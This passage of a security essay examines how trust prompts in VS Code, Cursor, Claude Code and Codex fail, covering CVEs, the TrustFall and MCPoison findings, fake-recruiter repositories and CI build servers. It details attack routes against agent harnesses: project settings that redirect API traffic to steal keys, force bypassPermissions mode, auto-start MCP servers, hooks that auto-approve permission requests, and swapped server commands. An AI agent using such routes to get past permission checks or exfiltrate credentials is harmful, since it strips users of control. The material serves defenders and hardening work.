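That advice assumes that a person does the reviewing. A developer who wants an agent to check an unfamiliar project for anything suspicious has to trust the folder first. Trusting it enables the agent, but also the tasks and settings that the agent was supposed to inspect.

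### Trust that depends on location

When a user trusts a folder, VS Code also trusts every folder inside it. Microsoft suggests keeping known repositories under one trusted parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another that stays untrusted. Dias described a similar setup in 2021, with a trusted folder for his organisation's source code and a "scratch" folder for everything else.

The scheme works as long as people put each new project in the right folder. A stranger's repository cloned into the trusted parent folder opens with full trust and no prompt. VS Code shows that the repository's folder inherits its trust, but hides the usual button for withdrawing it. *Shift Left Starts in the IDE* (Bisi, 2026), a hardening checklist for VS Code users, recommends that they stop trusting parent folders. This is safer, but it brings back the frequent prompts that trusting a parent folder was meant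 to prevent.

A similar problem arises when a later pull brings new tasks or settings into a trusted folder. The folder stays trusted because the list records paths. Dias promised users who agreed to trust a folder, "We're not going to bug you again". Browsers hold back an extension update that requires more access, but Workspace Trust has no comparable step.

VS Code is designed to skip the trust prompt in some cases. As of November 2026, a window with no folder open runs with full trust by default. VS Code also automatically trusts some remote environments, such as a running Docker container the user attaches to, because they are treated as managed environments. If the user adds an untrusted folder to a window that already holds trusted ones, VS Code asks whether to trust it, and if the user declines, the whole window enters Restricted Mode.

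### Cursor's default

In September 2025 the security company Oasis Security reported that Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust turned off. VS Code tasks can be set to run when a folder opens. With the feature off, opening a stranger's project in Cursor could start such a task without asking the developer, before the model had read anything. Cursor had inherited the check from VS Code, so the only fault was the default setting.

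Such a default has an obvious commercial reason. People install Cursor for its agent, and Restricted Mode disables agents. Microsoft's testers thought the editor was broken when they lost tasks and extensions, and a new Cursor user would have more reason to think so if the agent didn't work.

Cursor's default may have changed between the September 2025 report and the end of 2026, since a vendor can change it in any update. Users can check the value of `security.workspace.trust.enabled` in the editor's settings. If it is false, the editor never shows the trust prompt. Editors built on VS Code can have their own trust flaws even with the feature on. Vulners also lists one in Kiro before version 0.8.0, where specially made project files bypassed the trust protections when a user opened the folder.

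### Recruiters who ask for trust

Workspace Trust can work as designed and still fail if an attacker persuades the user to trust a malicious project. In a campaign that security researchers call Contagious Interview, fake recruiters approach developers about a job, send them a project as part of the supposed interview, and persuade them to clone and trust it. The project then runs the attackers' code with the developer's authority.

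In January 2026 Jamf, a company that sells security and management software for Apple devices, described malicious repositories that used VS Code's task files in this way. Techzine's *Misuse of VS Code tasks poses risk to developers* summarises the case. The task file contained commands for macOS, Windows and Linux that fetched code from an outside server and installed a backdoor. The backdoor collected information about the machine and kept a connection open so the attackers could run more code. Because the backdoor's code was hosted outside the repository, security tools that scanned the repository had less to detect.

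VS Code did not run the task until the user granted trust, and it also warned about tasks that start automatically. Techzine objects that the dialog visually emphasized the button for continuing, while the risks appeared only in the text. A VS Code team member defended the design in a long Hacker News discussion of Jamf's findings. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026), the team member argued that Workspace Trust exists to prevent this very attack, and that people who click through the warning bypass the protection.

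That is a fair description of the software, but a less convincing account of what the user did wrong. The candidate in a fake interview may read the dialog carefully and answer it honestly, because the question is about the authors, whom the candidate believes to be a prospective employer. A better-designed button would help someone who clicks without reading, but nothing in the editor can correct this candidate's false belief. Dias had admitted that VS Code cannot tell where code came from or whether it is malicious, and left that judgement to the user because the user "know[s] where the code came from". Attackers who pose as recruiters exploit that assumption.

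A candidate who refuses would also lose the interview, since the assignment usually involves running the project. Xeito's *Run a Take-Home Repo Safely in VS Code* (2026), a guide from a job-search site, suggests opening such assignments in Restricted Mode, reading the task file and `package.json` first, and using a virtual machine or container where necessary. The virtual machine or container is the most useful suggestion, because a hostile project can do much less harm in a disposable environment with no credentials on it if the candidate has misjudged the recruiter.

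### The link that installed an extension

On 17 September 2026, Omri Dar of the security company Remedio published *Bypassing VS Code Workspace Trust with a Single Link*, which showed that an attacker could sometimes succeed without the user agreeing to trust the workspace. Digital Matters' *One Link Can Bypass VS Code Workspace Trust* (2026) reports the same finding.

The attack combined two gaps. VS Code supports links that run one of the editor's own commands instead of opening a web page. Microsoft had removed such links from the formatted preview of text files after a vulnerability in 2022, but they still worked in the raw text view. Such a link in a project's README could make the editor install an extension from a file in the same project. VS Code checked neither the signature nor the publisher of an extension installed this way. Its one trust check applied only if the extension's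 manifest declared that the extension did not support untrusted folders, so an attacker, who writes the manifest, could avoid the check by declaring support.

A single control-click started the extension immediately with the user's authority, and it ran again whenever VS Code started, in any project. The original folder stayed in Restricted Mode and never appeared on the list of trusted folders. Following Microsoft's advice to read a project before trusting it would have put a user in the position the attack required.

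The attacker had to know the full path where the victim would store the project, so Remedio considered the automatic version suitable for chosen targets but not for wide distribution. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate and did not add it to the public CVE list of vulnerabilities. The latest stable release on the day of publication had no fix. Digital Matters recommends turning off clickable links in the editor through user settings and, for organisations, allowing only approved extensions.

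The moderate rating makes sense if one considers the click and the path. But the declaration of support for Restricted Mode was designed to let well-meaning authors state what their extensions could safely do. On this route, VS Code used it to decide whether an unknown extension could be installed, which it was never suited to. The spell checker had a similar flaw, in that the untrusted party supplied the evidence that it could be trusted.

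### How much one answer can settle

Microsoft's experience with the alternatives supports asking once about the whole folder. Separate prompts multiplied and confused people, and people overlooked a discreet notification. Developers can also often answer a question about authors without reading any code. Someone who opens a colleague's project knows whose it is, and one approval per folder is probably about as much attention as that situation needs. A person who declines can still browse and edit the files.

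In July 2026, Forever Security reported that a file in a project could read the rest of the disk through the browsers built into several AI coding tools. Microsoft and Anthropic declined its reports on the grounds that the user had trusted the folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because an AI tool is unusable otherwise. He concluded that the trust prompt gives users no protection.

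Weizman was writing just after a report of his had been rejected, and he doesn't say how many people refuse to grant trust. His phrase "zero protection" is also too strong, because Restricted Mode stops automatic tasks from running while a developer looks at the files, and a developer who only wants to read them can stay in that mode. But his explanation of why people agree fits what Microsoft saw in 2021, when users in Restricted Mode tried to return to the normal editor, and it fits the Android research on installation screens. A developer who opens a folder to use an agent has one button that makes the agent work, so pressing it is weak evidence that they have judged whether the folder's authors can be trusted.

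The vendors' replies also show that a user who trusts a folder may have meant "let the agent work on this code", while vendors take it to mean "accept whatever this project can do to my machine". Workspace Trust is therefore only partly an explicit grant. VS Code stores the user's decision where the repository cannot change it, but the decision covers a whole folder and everything the editor may ever do with its contents.

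Dividing the trust decision into narrower permissions need not bring back all the old prompts. Bisi advises turning off automatic tasks for every project, trusted or not. Once a user has done this, opening a trusted folder no longer starts its tasks, though the user can still run them manually. For agents, VS Code's security checklist combines Restricted Mode for unreviewed projects with a sandbox and network limits on supported platforms. The sandbox and network limits still apply after the user trusts a project and Restricted Mode no longer protects them.

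## Claude Code's trust prompt, on developers' machines and build servers

Claude Code shows a trust prompt when a developer starts it in a new folder. Unlike VS Code, it has no restricted mode for inspecting the folder first, because little of it is usable without the agent. The prompt's value therefore depends on what the harness does before the user answers and what the user knows when answering. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic published advisories about four flaws involving the prompt and a project's settings.

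### Hooks behind a vague warning

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research, part of a security company, describe three of the four. In July 2025 they gave a test project a hook that would open the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code showed its trust prompt, with a note that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and they accepted. Claude Code asked before running shell commands that its model proposed, so they expected it to ask again before running the hook, but the calculator opened immediately.

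In this case the check came at the right time, because the hook waited for the user's answer, but the warning was poorly worded. Anthropic's advisory, which the code-hosting company GitLab reproduces as *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), acknowledges that the warning did not make clear that accepting it would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning but did not change the behaviour.

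### Settings that took effect too early

The new warning mentioned that commands in `.mcp.json`, the file that defines a project's MCP servers, might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu then looked for a way to start a server without consent and found two settings keys that approve servers in advance. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server the project defines, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves the ones it names. Teams use these keys to give new colleagues the same tools without setup, but a stranger's settings file could contain them too. When the researchers started Claude Code in a project with these settings, the server's command ran immediately, and the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust prompt.

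This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), attributes it to a bug in the prompt's implementation. Anthropic's fix kept the servers from starting until the user had answered the prompt, even if the project's settings approved them.

CVE-2026-21852 allowed a project's settings file to set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the environment variable that holds the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Donenfeld and Vanunu had pointed it at a proxy on their own machine to watch the traffic, and saw several requests go out before they could answer the trust prompt. Every request carried their full API key, the secret that identifies a paying account, and some also seemed to contain file names and recent commit messages. A hostile project could set the variable to the address of an attacker's server, which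 would receive the key as soon as the victim started Claude Code. Like Hardy's compiler, the harness used its own authority on a destination that somebody else had named.

The researchers also examined what an attacker could do with a stolen key. Anthropic's API groups keys into workspaces, and every key in a workspace can see the files stored there, including those that colleagues uploaded. The API blocked downloads of uploaded files but allowed downloads of files created by Claude's code execution tool, so the researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file and downloaded the copy. One developer who opened a malicious project could thus expose a whole team's stored files. According to the researchers, Anthropic's fix was to prevent Claude Code from making API requests until the user had accepted the trust prompt.

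CVE-2026-33068 allowed a project's settings to suppress the trust prompt. The key `permissions.defaultMode` sets the permission mode in which a session starts. According to Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code read this key from the settings files, including the project's own, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. If the project's settings set the key to `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt and could start in that mode, which also skips later permission prompts.

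| Flaw | Project setting that Claude Code honoured | Check that came too late | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Advance approval of the project's MCP servers | The user's answer to the trust prompt | 8.7 | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | The user's answer to the trust prompt | 5.3 | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | `permissions.defaultMode` | The decision whether to show the trust prompt | 8.8 or 7.7 | 2.1.53 |

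The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score and fixed version for CVE-2026-21852 come from The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. CVE-2026-33068 has two scores because GitLab uses CVSS version 3.1, while OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, uses version 4.0. The 8.7 for CVE-2025-59536 is also a version 4.0 score, so it should be compared with OSV's 7.7. Those two ratings differ in only one term, which records that an attack through CVE-2026-33068 requires some precondition on the victim's side. The 5.3 for the leaked key looks low given what Donenfeld and Vanunu did with the key they leaked.

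In all three cases, Claude Code applied a file's settings before the user had decided whether to trust the folder it came from. With CVE-2026-33068, the settings determined whether the trust prompt appeared. With CVE-2025-59536, they supplied the answer on the user's behalf. With the redirected address, the prompt still appeared, but the damage was done before anyone could reply. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a similar problem outside settings files, in which a project's Git configuration ran code before the same prompt.

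A harness can avoid the whole group of faults if it uses only records outside the repository to decide whether to ask, and takes nothing from the repository that could widen its powers until the user answers. Claude Code has moved towards this. In October 2026, Anthropic listed more project settings that, like allow rules, take effect only once the user trusts the folder: access to additional directories, plugin sources, and "most" environment variables. Because only "most" variables wait, someone at Anthropic has to classify each one correctly, including any added later.

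### TrustFall

*TrustFall*, published in May 2026 by Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, covers what happens after the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky tested Claude Code 2.1.129 with a project that defined an MCP server and approved it in the project's own settings file. When he pressed Enter at the prompt, the server started with all of the user's authority and no sandbox.

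In the small web project traced earlier, the developer had to approve the database server in a separate prompt. Here that prompt never appeared, because the project's settings had already approved the server. A server definition can also hold an entire short program in its command's arguments, where a reviewer or scanner that looks only for unfamiliar script files would miss it. Adversa AI adds that a project's allow rules can have a similar effect, though less directly, because the model still has to make the tool call that the rule approves.

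The company then tried three other command-line agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All three started the project's servers once the tester trusted the folder. They differed in how much the user could learn from the prompt, as the table shows for May 2026.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list each server? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
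| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI gave its users the most information. However, the project's author chooses the servers' names, and Adversa expects an attacker to pick something dull such as "linter" or "formatter". Users would be more likely to notice something wrong if they could see the command behind each name.

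Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code, and the user could trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers turned off, or refuse. Version 2.1 replaced this with a "Quick safety check", which asks whether the user created the project or trusts it. The new prompt says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but an MCP server can also read files outside the folder, including the user's SSH keys and every other project on the machine.

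### What a user agrees to

Anthropic declined the report. According to Adversa, Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, and holds that a user who accepts it has consented to all of that configuration, including `.mcp.json` and the settings file. CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user accepted, but on this view the user has agreed to code that runs afterwards.

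Adversa objects that the user consents without being told what the consent covers, though it does not dispute where Anthropic draws the boundary. It points out that, at the time, a project that requested `bypassPermissions` triggered a separate warning in red text, with "No, exit" preselected. A project that approved its own MCP servers did not, although a server can act without the model's involvement and `bypassPermissions` only matters when the model calls a tool. Anthropic answered that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that the red warning adds a layer of protection to one without implying that the other lacks a boundary.

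Anthropic's view has much in its favor. A developer who trusts a project will often run its tests and build scripts, which have the same authority as an MCP server. Microsoft's experience with VS Code also suggests that people soon tire of answering a separate question for every route to code execution.

The advisory about hooks is harder to reconcile with that position. Those hooks also ran only after the user had accepted the prompt, yet Anthropic treated the unclear warning as a security flaw and corrected it. By that standard, the prompt's wording is part of the boundary. The cases differ because the newer prompt does mention that Claude Code can execute files. But it no longer mentions MCP servers, and it doesn't mention programs that can reach beyond the folder. Adversa has the better case on the narrow question of whether the May 2026 prompt informed users.

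Better wording may not protect many people. Adversa itself says that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, much as most Android users ignored permission lists. Removing the middle option may have done more harm than the wording. Someone who only wants the agent to explain an unfamiliar project doesn't need that project's servers, and the old prompt let them use the agent with the servers off.

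The prompt has changed since Adversa's test. By October 2026 it listed the allow rules that a folder would add, so users could see one of the settings Adversa had complained about. Anthropic's account of settings files from the same month does not list the two keys that approve MCP servers among the settings that wait for trust or among the values that a project file cannot set. The behaviour may have changed since version 2.1.129, so anyone who relies on the separate server prompt should check how the installed version treats both keys.

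### Keys that a project may not set

A vendor can also make the harness ignore a dangerous key when it comes from a project file. This protects even users who accept the trust prompt without reading it, whereas holding the key back until they accept protects only those who refuse.

Adversa's report contradicts itself about whether Anthropic had blocked project files from setting `bypassPermissions`. In one place it says that version 2.1.53 blocked the value, and in another that project files could still set it, subject to the red warning. According to Anthropic's advisory on CVE-2026-33068, version 2.1.53 corrected an error in the order of two steps. The block came only with version 2.1.257. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa tested, a project could therefore still request the mode, and the user could refuse it at the red warning.

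Adversa also states that version 2.0.65 blocked `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` from project files. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who reported that flaw and worked with Anthropic on the repairs, describe only a delay until the user accepts the trust prompt. Their account fits Anthropic's later statement that most environment variables wait for trust. Once a user trusts a hostile project, Claude Code may therefore not prevent the API key from being sent to a server the project chooses.

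The list of blocked keys has grown gradually. According to Adversa, by May 2026 it included the settings for auto mode, in which Claude Code approves calls to its built-in tools by itself, and a key that suppresses the warning about dangerous modes. If that key were not blocked, a project could request a dangerous mode and silence the warning about it. In October, Anthropic documented that project files could not set most of the variables that control telemetry export. In November, it explained that Claude Code ignores a project's `modelPicker` key so that a cloned repository cannot relabel the menu of models.

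Such a block has to cover both the shared and the local settings files in the project folder. Adversa warned that a block on the shared file alone would be easy to avoid, because a stranger can commit the local file too. Anthropic's block on `bypassPermissions` covers both.

Adversa wants Anthropic to treat the server approval keys and allow rules the same way. Under its proposal, each member of a team that shares MCP servers would approve them once in their user settings. This would be less convenient, and because user settings apply to every project, a developer who set `enableAllProjectMcpServers` there would also approve the servers in every stranger's repository. A list of approved names is narrower, but a hostile project can give its server a name already on the list. Adversa therefore also asks for a one-time approval of each new server. For that approval to be an explicit grant, the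 harness would have to record the command and project along with the name, and ask again when the command changed.

### Settings that an administrator controls

An organisation can take some of these decisions away from both the project and the developer. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* described in August 2026 how an administrator can put a settings file in a system directory, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, or deliver the same settings through device-management software or Anthropic's web console. Anthropic's sample file bars the agent's tools from reading two sets of secrets and turns off `bypassPermissions` mode. It also sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other settings file.

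Adversa recommends such a file to individual developers too, since anyone with administrator rights on a laptop can create one. It suggests setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to false, limiting `enabledMcpjsonServers` to known names or an empty list, and locking the allow rules. Setting the first to false should work, because a managed value overrides the project's. It is less certain that the lists will work, because in October 2026 Anthropic named only four exceptions to the rule that lists merge, all concerning models. By that rule, an empty managed list would not remove the names a project adds. `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` solves this for allow rules. For servers, an administrator should test the policy on a harmless project before relying on it.

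When there are several managed sources, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked one that sets at least one policy key, and ignores nearly everything in the others without a warning. The web console ranks above device policy, which ranks above the managed settings file. If a company has a careful file on every laptop and somebody later sets a single preference in the console, the file stops applying, except for a few keys that Claude Code reads from every managed source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

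Claude Code also skips the console's policy when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points somewhere other than Anthropic's API. An organisation that relies on the console alone may therefore lose its policy if someone changes this variable, which also exposed API keys in CVE-2026-21852. A policy stored on the machine does not depend on the connection to Anthropic's API, and the operating system can stop ordinary users from editing it. Anthropic-hosted cloud sessions still need the console because they run on other machines and do not have access to the laptop's files.

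Administrators can also use the managed setting `requiredMinimumVersion` to stop outdated copies of Claude Code from starting, including versions that still contain the three CVEs. The setting does not end sessions that are already running, and some developers leave sessions open for weeks.

None of this shrinks the authority of a server once the policy permits it, because the administrator has only decided which servers may start.

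### Build servers

Many projects use continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. GitHub's service, GitHub Actions, reads a workflow file that divides the work into jobs, then runs each job on a machine called a runner. Anthropic publishes a component for these workflows, `claude-code-action`, which teams use for tasks such as having Claude Code review pull requests.

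The action starts Claude Code on the runner through a software library, not in a terminal. Adversa reported in May 2026 that the trust prompt therefore never appears and the session proceeds as if someone had accepted it. The action also approved all of the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker needed only a `.mcp.json` file in the branch that the action processed, without any settings file to approve the server. Anthropic argued about TrustFall that accepting the trust prompt makes a project's configuration legitimate, but here nobody accepts it. The closest thing to consent is the maintainers' decision to run the action on that branch.

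Adversa tested this on its own repository. Within seconds of the workflow's start, the test server had sent the job's environment variables, including a fake secret the testers had planted, to an outside address. The test shows that a project's MCP server can read what the job can read, but not that any stranger could obtain a real project's secrets this way. Adversa controlled both sides, and a stranger's access would depend on what GitHub gives to the job.

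Unattended runs also lack the dialog that an interactive session opens when a settings file contains an error. Anthropic noted in October 2026 that a non-interactive run skips the broken file or values and continues. If the skipped part contained the project's deny rules, they don't apply. A team that needs certain restrictions on a build server should put them in managed settings, which Claude Code keeps enforcing even if a single entry is invalid.

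In November 2026, Anthropic added the setting `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting` for terminal sessions and the subagents they start. When it is on, Claude Code refuses tool calls that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, and the model continues with something else. This is the right default when nobody is watching, but it does not restrict an MCP server's own code.

### Which credentials the job holds

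A job that runs an agent usually holds a temporary token from GitHub, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for working with the repository, and an API key for reaching the agent's model. Maintainers may also have added deployment keys, certificates for signing releases, or logins for cloud services. Any process in the job can generally use any credential the job exposes to it.

GitHub limits this for forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. Strangers usually propose changes from a fork because they cannot create branches in the original. When such a proposal triggers a workflow through the ordinary `pull_request` event, GitHub by default makes the token read-only and withholds the project's other secrets. A hostile MCP server in that job could still use the runner's network connection and processing time and read the source code, which anyone can already read if the project is public, but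 it could not push a commit or publish a release.

The same rule withholds stored API keys, so a review agent that needs one will not work on a stranger's pull request. Maintainers therefore have a reason to use another event, `pull_request_target`, which runs the workflow with the original repository's secrets and can give it a token with write access. This is reasonably safe if the workflow handles only the maintainers' own files. If it downloads the stranger's branch and starts an agent there, the stranger's configuration runs in a job that has access to the project's credentials.

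The protection for forks does not apply to branches inside the repository. An attacker who has taken over a contributor's account can create such a branch, and its jobs receive any secrets the workflow passes to them.

Maintainers can narrow the token further with a `permissions` block, for the whole workflow or for one job. A job that only reads code needs `contents: read`, and one that posts comments on a pull request needs `pull-requests: write`. Once the block names any permission, GitHub sets almost all the others to none. GitHub applies this attenuation before the agent reads any files. However, an ordinary `pull_request` run uses the workflow file from the proposed change, so someone with a branch in the repository can edit the block. Someone working from a fork can edit it too, but can't gain write access that way under the default settings.

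A project can use job-level permissions to run the agent without write access. One job runs the agent with a read-only token and saves its review as text. Another job, which has permission to post comments, publishes the text without running the agent or opening the contributor's files. Capsicum's designers divided gzip in a similar way. A hostile server in the agent's job could still falsify the review, so the publishing job should treat the text as untrusted and never execute it.

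The `permissions` block controls only what GitHub's token can do. A deployment key in the same job remains readable however few permissions the token has, so it should be in a separate job that never runs the agent. The model's API key has to stay with the agent. Given what Donenfeld and Vanunu could do with an API key, a key for build servers should have a low spending limit and its own workspace with no shared files.

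Adversa goes further and advises against running Claude Code unattended on untrusted pull requests. It recommends running the agent only on reviewed code, for example after a merge into the main branch. This prevents the attack by strangers, but the agent can then no longer review code before it is merged, which is why many teams install one. For teams that keep the agent's review before merging, Adversa suggests a check that fails when a pull request adds or changes `.mcp.json`. The check has to finish before the agent's job begins, because a malicious server can read the secrets as soon as it starts.

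Maintainers can also have the workflow take `.mcp.json` and the settings files from their own branch, and only the source code from the contributor. The contributor's servers and hooks then never start. But if the agent runs the project's tests, it still executes the contributor's code, with access to any credentials the job exposes to it.

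## Codex hook review and what an approval covers

In OpenAI's Codex, trusting a project does not approve its hooks. *Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) traces how OpenAI separated the two decisions over three releases in April and May 2026. Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks and execution policies (rules about the commands Codex may run) from projects the user had not trusted. Version 0.129.0 required the user to review each hook, even in a trusted project. Version 0.131.0 added a separate start-up screen for that review.

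When the user approves a hook, Codex stores a hash of its definition, the entry that contains the command line. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of text, and in practice any change to the text gives a different string. If the definition's hash later differs from the stored one, Codex skips the hook. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* that changing one character of the command is enough to send a hook back for review. Browsers also ask again when an extension update requires more access, but they compare lists of permissions, whereas Codex compares the command itself.

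According to OpenAI's 2026 documentation page *Hooks*, the review also covers hooks from plugins and from the user's own configuration. Only managed hooks, which an administrator installs, skip it. If two hooks match the same event, Codex starts both at once, even if they come from different sources, so a developer cannot write a personal hook that stops a project's hook from starting. To prevent it from running, the developer has to leave the project's hook unapproved or disable it on the `/hooks` screen. An administrator can make Codex ignore every hook that is not managed.

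Attackers have already added hooks to projects that users had trusted. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious npm packages that added hooks to Claude Code projects, and these hooks ran each time a developer reopened the project. Codex would have skipped such a hook until the user reviewed it. But the package had probably already run code on the machine to add the hook, so the review would mainly have kept the attacker from running code again in every later session.

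Nobody is present on a build server to review hooks. For automation that checks hooks by other means, OpenAI provides the option `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust`, which runs all enabled hooks for one session without a stored approval. A team that used it on strangers' branches would lose the protection of hook review where it needs it most. OpenAI has been stricter about trust in the project as a whole. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in version 0.169.0, released on 13 November, for `codex exec`, the command for unattended runs. With the fix, the command keeps project configuration and MCP servers off in an untrusted directory, even if the sandbox allows writing there. Saving a decision to trust the project requires the `--trust` option. In May, by contrast, Anthropic's component for GitHub workflows proceeded as if a user had accepted the trust prompt.

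### The script behind the definition

A hook's definition often only names a script. Most of the examples in OpenAI's documentation run a Python file from the repository's `.codex/hooks` folder. Datadog Security Labs points out that the review does not cover the contents of such files. If a later commit changes the Python file but not the command line, the hash still matches, and Codex runs the new code under the old approval. As with `npm test` in the small web project, the developer has approved a name, and the repository's files determine what code it runs.

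This gap is most serious for hooks that help decide permissions. A Codex hook for the `PermissionRequest` event runs when Codex is about to ask the user for approval. If the hook allows the request, the user is never asked. OpenAI's sample definition for this event also points to a script inside the repository, so after a developer approves such a hook, later commits can rewrite the script that decides future requests. A personal hook for the same event gives the developer some protection, because any denial overrides an approval.

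OpenAI could include the script in the hash, which would catch edits to the script itself. But a script can import other files, call installed packages or download something when it runs. To detect every relevant change, Codex would have to identify in advance everything the script will use.

Storing the script outside the repository is simpler. OpenAI's session-start example keeps its script in the user's home directory. A commit then can't change the approved definition or the file it names. A developer who wants to keep a project's hook could read its script, copy it to the home directory and define the hook in personal settings. The copy wouldn't include the project's later improvements until the developer updated it.

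A hook defined in a user's personal settings needs a fixed path to its copy of the script. OpenAI recommends that repository hooks find their scripts from the root of the current git repository, but in personal settings that path would lead to a different file in every project. Since Codex loads personal hooks even in untrusted projects, a hook the user had approved could run a script supplied by an untrusted project. For managed hooks, OpenAI advises absolute paths and leaves administrators to install the scripts separately.

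### Programs that start without a hook

Datadog Security Labs responded to the new hook review by looking for project configuration that could run code without declaring a hook. It found one way to do this in Codex and another in Claude Code.

The Datadog Security Labs test of Codex used a local MCP server, which a project's Codex configuration can define. Once the tester had trusted the project, Codex started the server's process before the first prompt. Codex required no second review, and the model did not have to call any of the server's tools. The test used version 0.143.0, released after all three of OpenAI's changes to hooks. Adversa AI had found the same weakness in four other agents in its TrustFall tests.

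Claude Code has no separate review for hooks. Datadog Security Labs found that a reviewer who looked only for hooks would miss programs run through the project's environment settings. During start-up, Claude Code calls ordinary development tools to gather information about the repository. After the user trusted the project, its environment settings could change which program ran for one of those calls. This again happened before the first prompt and without approval for any shell command.

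Users can still learn something useful from Codex's hook review when a project is benign, but the review does little against a malicious project while other settings can start a program with the same authority, because the attacker chooses which setting to use. Complete mediation would require a check wherever the harness starts a process for a project, whichever setting triggered it. Codex could apply its existing hash check to server definitions, although the check would again miss changes to the server's script.

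Environment settings are harder to check because they contain no command to review. The harness starts the tool, and the project changes only the conditions it runs under. Datadog Security Labs argues that a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete, since any program can give its own meaning to a variable. A short list of variables that a project may set would be safer, but it would break some projects that rely on other variables.

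Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. It also suggests watching for programs that an agent starts from inside the project folder before the first prompt. Legitimate MCP servers start the same way, so this check would often raise false alarms. Datadog is developing a product that detects attacks on coding agents, so it has a reason to stress the limits of manual review, but a disposable environment works without that product.

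### Names, definitions and contents

Some older developer tools tie approval more closely to the code that will run. When a user enters a project's folder in a terminal, direnv loads environment variables from a file called `.envrc`, which can contain commands. According to the direnv manual, the tool blocks a new `.envrc` until the user types `direnv allow`, because otherwise any downloaded repository could erase the user's disk as soon as they entered its folder. If the file changes after approval, its hash no longer matches and direnv blocks it again, according to a guide from LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory.

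With direnv, the user approves the program itself, so the hash covers the first code that runs. But an `.envrc` can also load other scripts that the hash doesn't cover, which leaves the same gap as in a Codex hook. devenv, a tool for setting up development environments, closes part of that gap. Its documentation provides an `.envrc` that downloads a script and specifies the script's required SHA-256 hash. Approving this `.envrc` therefore also fixes the content of the downloaded script. A hook definition could include its own script's hash in the same way.

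Cursor's handling of MCP servers had the opposite weakness. In CVE-2025-54136, nicknamed MCPoison, an MCP entry kept its approval even if it changed after the user approved it, because Cursor did not compare the approved version with the one about to run. Anyone who could edit the project's configuration could therefore add a harmless server, wait for users to approve it, and then replace it.

Elliot Belt, a security tester, found the same class of flaw in Claude Code versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63, from early 2026. His *MCP Config Swap* reports that the approval prompt showed a server's command and arguments, but Claude Code then stored only the server's name. When he replaced the command behind an approved name, Claude Code started the new program in the next session without asking for approval again. The prompt also did not show some parts of the server's configuration entry, such as its environment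 variables.

Anthropic closed the report without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability, reasoning that someone who can change a project's `.mcp.json`, for instance through a merged pull request, already has considerable trust within the project. Both Cursor and Claude Code let an approved entry change, but only Cursor's flaw received a CVE number. Anthropic's argument has some force when maintainers have reviewed and merged the change, because the same attacker could have altered the build script. But accepting that argument makes the server prompt much less useful, because a user who reads the command carefully and approves it has in effect agreed to any future command with that name.

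Belt proposes storing a hash of the whole entry and showing the user what has changed. This would catch a swapped command but not another attack he describes, in which the entry runs a package from a public registry and the attacker publishes a malicious version of that package. The entry's text, and therefore its hash, stays the same. To prevent this, the entry would also have to pin the package's content.

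| What the approval is tied to | Example | Change that brings a new question | Change that passes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repository's folder | Claude Code's trust prompt, August 2026 | Opening a different repository | New configuration in the same repository |
| A server's name | MCP approvals in Claude Code 2.1.63 | A server with a new name | A new command under an approved name |
| An exact definition | Codex hooks since version 0.129.0 | Any edit to the definition | An edit to the script it names |
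| A file's content | direnv's `.envrc` | Any edit to the file | An edit to another script that the file loads |

### A branch switch inside a trusted folder

A git repository can hold many versions of a project in separate branches. When a developer switches branches, git replaces the files in the folder, including any settings files, but the folder's location stays the same. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (6 August 2026) shows how this affects an approval tied to the folder.

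In the report's example, the maintainer of an open-source project trusted the project in Claude Code months ago. A stranger now submits a fix in a pull request, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch and opens Claude Code to help review it. The branch's `.mcp.json` file defines a server, which Claude Code immediately starts with the maintainer's authority. In Immersive Labs' test, the server started before the tester had typed anything, and even without a signed-in account.

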